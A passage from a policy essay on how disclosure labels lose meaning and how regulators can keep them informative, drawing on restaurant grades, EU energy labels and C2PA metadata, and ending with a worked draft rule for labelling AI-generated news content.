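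The auditors must also apply the same standard every time. Bubb cites a study of restaurant inspections that found nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. In New York, a restaurant's score one year had little relation to its later scores. An inspector who gives every restaurant the same grade produces a universal disclosure, even if the restaurants differ greatly.

Outside groups have already audited some AI disclosures. AIAL graded developers' training-data summaries, and Indicator posted AI-generated images to see whether platforms would label them. The firms did not choose these auditors, so they could not pick lenient ones. But AIAL could see only the published text. It could tell that a summary left out the list of websites, but could not easily check whether the rest was true.

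An auditor with access to a developer's records could check much more. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on all developers. It could also protect auditors' right to publish, because Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators publish.

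### Grading the label

Grades help readers tell a serious case from a trivial one, which a single warning cannot do, but they need precise definitions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe EU guidelines that define a "common" side effect of a medicine as one that affects 1% to 10% of the people who take it. On average, patients thought "common" meant about 45%, and doctors about 25%. Patients who saw percentages also overestimated the risk, so numbers do not fully solve the problem.

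Energy labels are easier to grade because engineers can measure electricity use, whereas there is no comparable unit for how much of an article AI wrote. It may be better for an AI label to name the part that AI produced. In *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, Villegas Bravo (2024) gives the example of a supermarket commercial, where a label should distinguish an AI-generated jingle from deepfaked actors.

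Firms also concentrate on whatever the grade measures. Weil and colleagues report that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others or discourage high-risk patients. A cautious firm could instead give everything the most serious grade, so a penalty for false labels has to cover wrong grades too.

### Detail for machines and a rare label for people

A rule can require detailed disclosure to people or software that can use it, and reserve the public label for the cases that matter most. The label then stays rare enough to distinguish products.

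*Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) tested a label of this kind with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores by 12%, relative to restaurants with higher scores. Adding an alert that appeared only for the low-scoring restaurants then reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The alert was both rarer and more conspicuous than a score, so the study does not establish how much the rarity contributed.

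The European Union's 2017 energy label law divides information in a similar way. Shoppers see a grade on the appliance and can find more details in the public part of a database. Only regulators can see a separate part, which holds the test measurements and calculations. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) states that the database covers about two million models and received 6.6 million visits in 2025. Few members of the public know about it, but national inspectors say it saves them time.

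A similar database could hold AI developers' full lists of training data without revealing them to competitors. Developers could still fill it with generic text, and fewer people could notice. This remedy therefore works only if the regulator's staff read the entries and reject vague ones.

Detailed information about AI-generated images and recordings can be attached to the file. C2PA, an open technical standard, does this with a signed record of where the file came from and how it was edited. Software can read the record, so not every small edit needs a visible label.

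These records are easy to lose. Villegas Bravo points out that taking a screenshot or copying text drops the metadata, and cropping can remove a visible watermark. Audio is more likely to keep its records because people usually share the original file. Even when a file keeps its metadata, a platform may not show it to anyone, as The Washington Post found in a test.

A missing record is therefore poor evidence that a picture is real. A valid signature can show who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the picture is real, because someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen.

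### Certifying that something is absent

A "sesame-free" or "human-made" mark lets firms distinguish products that contain no sesame or AI-generated material. Firms cannot use the mark on products that carry an unneeded warning, or on products to which they have added sesame or AI-generated material. Readers can look for the mark instead of having to notice that a warning is missing.

It is hard to prove that a book was written without AI. An organisation that certifies human-made books could accept the author's word, inspect drafts or use detection software. Software is a weak check on its own because applicants can test their books with it before submitting them. Suppose authors submit 10,000 books, and 2,000 of them break the organisation's rules on AI. If the software detects 90% of those and wrongly flags none of the others, the organisation certifies 8,200 books, of which 200, or 2.4%,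 break the rules. But if the dishonest authors keep rewriting their books until they pass, all 10,000 are certified and 20% of them break the rules.

Drafts and editing histories are harder to fake, though AI can write a plausible first draft too. The organisation could interview a random sample of authors about their work and publish the names of those who cheated. Interviews would cost more, and the fee might keep out authors who wrote every word themselves, so readers should not assume that an uncertified book used AI.

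A human-made mark also needs a threshold for minor help. Almost nobody will qualify if using a spelling checker disqualifies an author, but if the rules allow extensive AI editing, almost everyone might qualify and the mark will no longer distinguish one book from another. Competing certifiers could attract authors by relaxing their rules, and few readers would know the difference. A law could at least protect an official mark from imitations. The EU's energy law, for example, forbids firms from putting labels that mimic the official one on products outside the scheme.

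### Regulating conduct instead

Sometimes lawmakers should regulate what firms do, so that the public's protection doesn't depend on people telling products apart. Weil and colleagues recommend considering such regulation when experts have no agreed way to measure a risk or nobody can explain it clearly. They favour a ban when leaving people to choose would allow an unacceptable hazard to continue, as with mercury in food.

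Bubb adds that the effects of a standard are easier to predict. The US government revised its fuel-economy labels for cars at about the same time as it raised its standards. It could estimate what the standards would achieve, but it had not tested the labels in the field and admitted that it might not learn how they affected purchases until they were in use.

The two approaches can also work together. The European Commission estimates that energy labels and minimum efficiency standards saved the average household about €317 in 2024. It attributes 27% of the savings, about €86, to the labels and most of the rest to the standards. The Commission runs the policy it is assessing, but its estimates suggest that a label can add to the savings from a standard.

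A conduct rule may be the most effective remedy for cookie banners. If the law banned a kind of tracking, websites would have no reason to ask permission for it. Lawmakers could also ban bakeries from adding sesame as a way to avoid cleaning their equipment. But a bakery could claim that it added the sesame for flavour, and the regulator would have to prove otherwise.

The main drawback is a loss of choice. Bubb mentions Per Se, one of New York's most expensive restaurants, which lost its A grade partly because it kept food at the wrong temperatures. A newspaper columnist complained that the temperature rules were incompatible with fine cooking. Diners who agreed could ignore the lower grade and eat there anyway, which they could not have done if inspectors had closed the restaurant.

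### Counting the labels

A label can be informative at first and become universal later, so the EU's energy-labelling law requires scales to be reviewed. The Commission must normally set a new scale so that it expects no products to qualify for the top class, A, at its introduction, and expects most models to take at least ten years to reach that class. If it expects the technology to keep improving, it must review the scale when it estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% are in classes A and B. After one round of rescaling, some products previously rated A+++ became B or C.

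The Commission's 2026 report describes two problems with these reviews. Manufacturers must register their models but do not have to report sales, so regulators need other data to estimate whether a label has reached the limit. The reviews are also slow: the label revisions of 2019 took four to five years, and five of the six product groups with a deadline of August 2023 were still waiting for a new label in June 2026. A rule about AI labels would need quicker reviews, because AI changes much faster than household appliances.

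Regulators also need to know why a label has become common. Companies may be labeling products that lack the property, or adding the property to products so that the label is true, and both can produce similar numbers of labels. Regulators would have to check the products to tell which had happened, and a penalty for false labels would help only with the first.

A regulator could compare the texts of documents that every firm must publish, such as training-data summaries, and look for sentences that appear, with small changes, in most of them. Counting these documents is no use because every firm has to publish one. The regulator could then ask each developer to replace the shared sentences or explain why the same answer is correct for everyone. Developers could disguise generic text by rewording it, so a person would still have to read the summaries.

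The table compares the remedies with the four routes to universal disclosure.

| Remedy | Adding the property | Over-warning | Asking everyone | Generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a specific fact | Little effect | Helps if someone can check it | Little effect | Helps |
| Set a threshold | Helps if it makes testing cheap | Helps | Helps by exempting minor uses | Little effect |
| Penalise false labels | Can make it worse | Helps | No effect | Little effect |
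| Grade the label | Helps if the firm must add a lot to change grade | Helps if wrong grades are costly | Little effect | Helps if the grades are precise |
| Safe harbour after an inquiry | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps if the inquiry must answer specific questions |
| Detail for machines, rare public label | Little effect | Helps | Helps if a browser can answer | Helps if experts read the detail |
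| Certify absence | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Regulate conduct | Helps if the rule covers additions | Helps if it replaces the warning | Helps | Helps if it replaces the document |
| Count and review | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Requires comparing the texts |

### Drafting an AI label

Suppose a legislature wants a label for articles and images on news websites. Its first draft has five clauses:

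1. Trigger. A publisher must label any item on a matter of public interest if AI generated it or changed its substance.
2. Grades. The label is "AI-generated" if AI produced most of the item, and "AI-assisted" if it produced less.
3. Minor help. Publishers do not label corrections to spelling, grammar or colour, or other changes that leave the substance alone.
4. False labels. An unnecessary label or a wrong grade carries the same fine as a missing label.
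5. Review. The regulator must review the rule when more than 30% of all published items carry a label.

The website in the earlier example publishes 600 human-written articles a month, 300 AI-assisted ones that an editor checks, and 100 unreviewed AI summaries. The draft rule requires 400 labels, and the publisher has to keep track of how its writers use AI.

A lawyer could suggest a cheaper way to comply. The publisher could use an AI tool to rewrite a paragraph in each of the 600 human-written articles, changing the substance slightly. It could also add enough press-release text to each of the 100 summaries that AI no longer produced most of the summary. All 1,000 articles would then truthfully carry the label "AI-assisted", so the penalty for false labels would not apply.

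The lawyer could also get around the review clause. If the publisher used a simple program to post 2,340 one-line weather notices a month, only 29.9% of its items would have a label. If other publishers did the same, the regulator would never have to review the rule.

The draft fails because its label depends on AI use, which a publisher can add to any article for almost nothing. A better label would depend on whether a person had checked the work. The repaired rule has the same five parts:

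1. Trigger. A publisher must put a visible label on an item of public interest if AI generated it or changed its substance and no named editor checked the facts.
2. Grades. The visible label reads "AI-generated, not checked" or "AI-assisted, not checked". If an editor has checked the item, the publisher records the AI use only in the page's metadata.
3. Minor help. The exemption stays the same.
4. False labels. Each year an auditor chosen by the regulator examines 30 labelled items and 100 unlabelled ones. The publisher owes no fine for up to three errors in each sample if it has kept a record of who checked each item and which facts they checked.
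5. Review. Publishers report how many views their labelled items receive. If these exceed 30% of all views across the industry, the regulator has six months to find out why and propose a change.

The trigger resembles the EU's rule for text, but readers would see the words "not checked" instead of having to know about an exception for human review. Readers who want to avoid AI altogether could set their browsers to display the metadata.

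A human-written article that is rewritten with AI no longer needs a visible label, provided an editor checks it. If the publisher labelled all 1,000 articles anyway, 900 of the labels would be false, and the auditor would find about 27 false labels in a sample of 30. If it labelled none of its 100 unreviewed summaries, it would have about a 99% chance of failing the check of unlabelled items.

A careful publisher would rarely fail. If 2% of its labels were wrong and 1% of its unlabelled items should have been labelled, it would have about a 2% chance of failing either check in a given year. The weather notices would no longer help a publisher avoid a review, because few people would view them.

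A publisher could still stop checking its AI articles and label them all truthfully. This would save money on editors, but readers could compare the site with competitors that check theirs. The label would become universal only if nearly every publisher did the same, and the review clause would then require the regulator to respond.

The weakest part of the repaired rule is the record of checks. An editor who approves 200 articles in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and an AI tool can easily fill in a list of facts that nobody checked. The auditor could look for implausible timings and ask editors about particular articles, but each audit would be more expensive. A law requiring human checks for certain subjects, such as election results, would have the same problem, because inspectors would have to rely on the same records.
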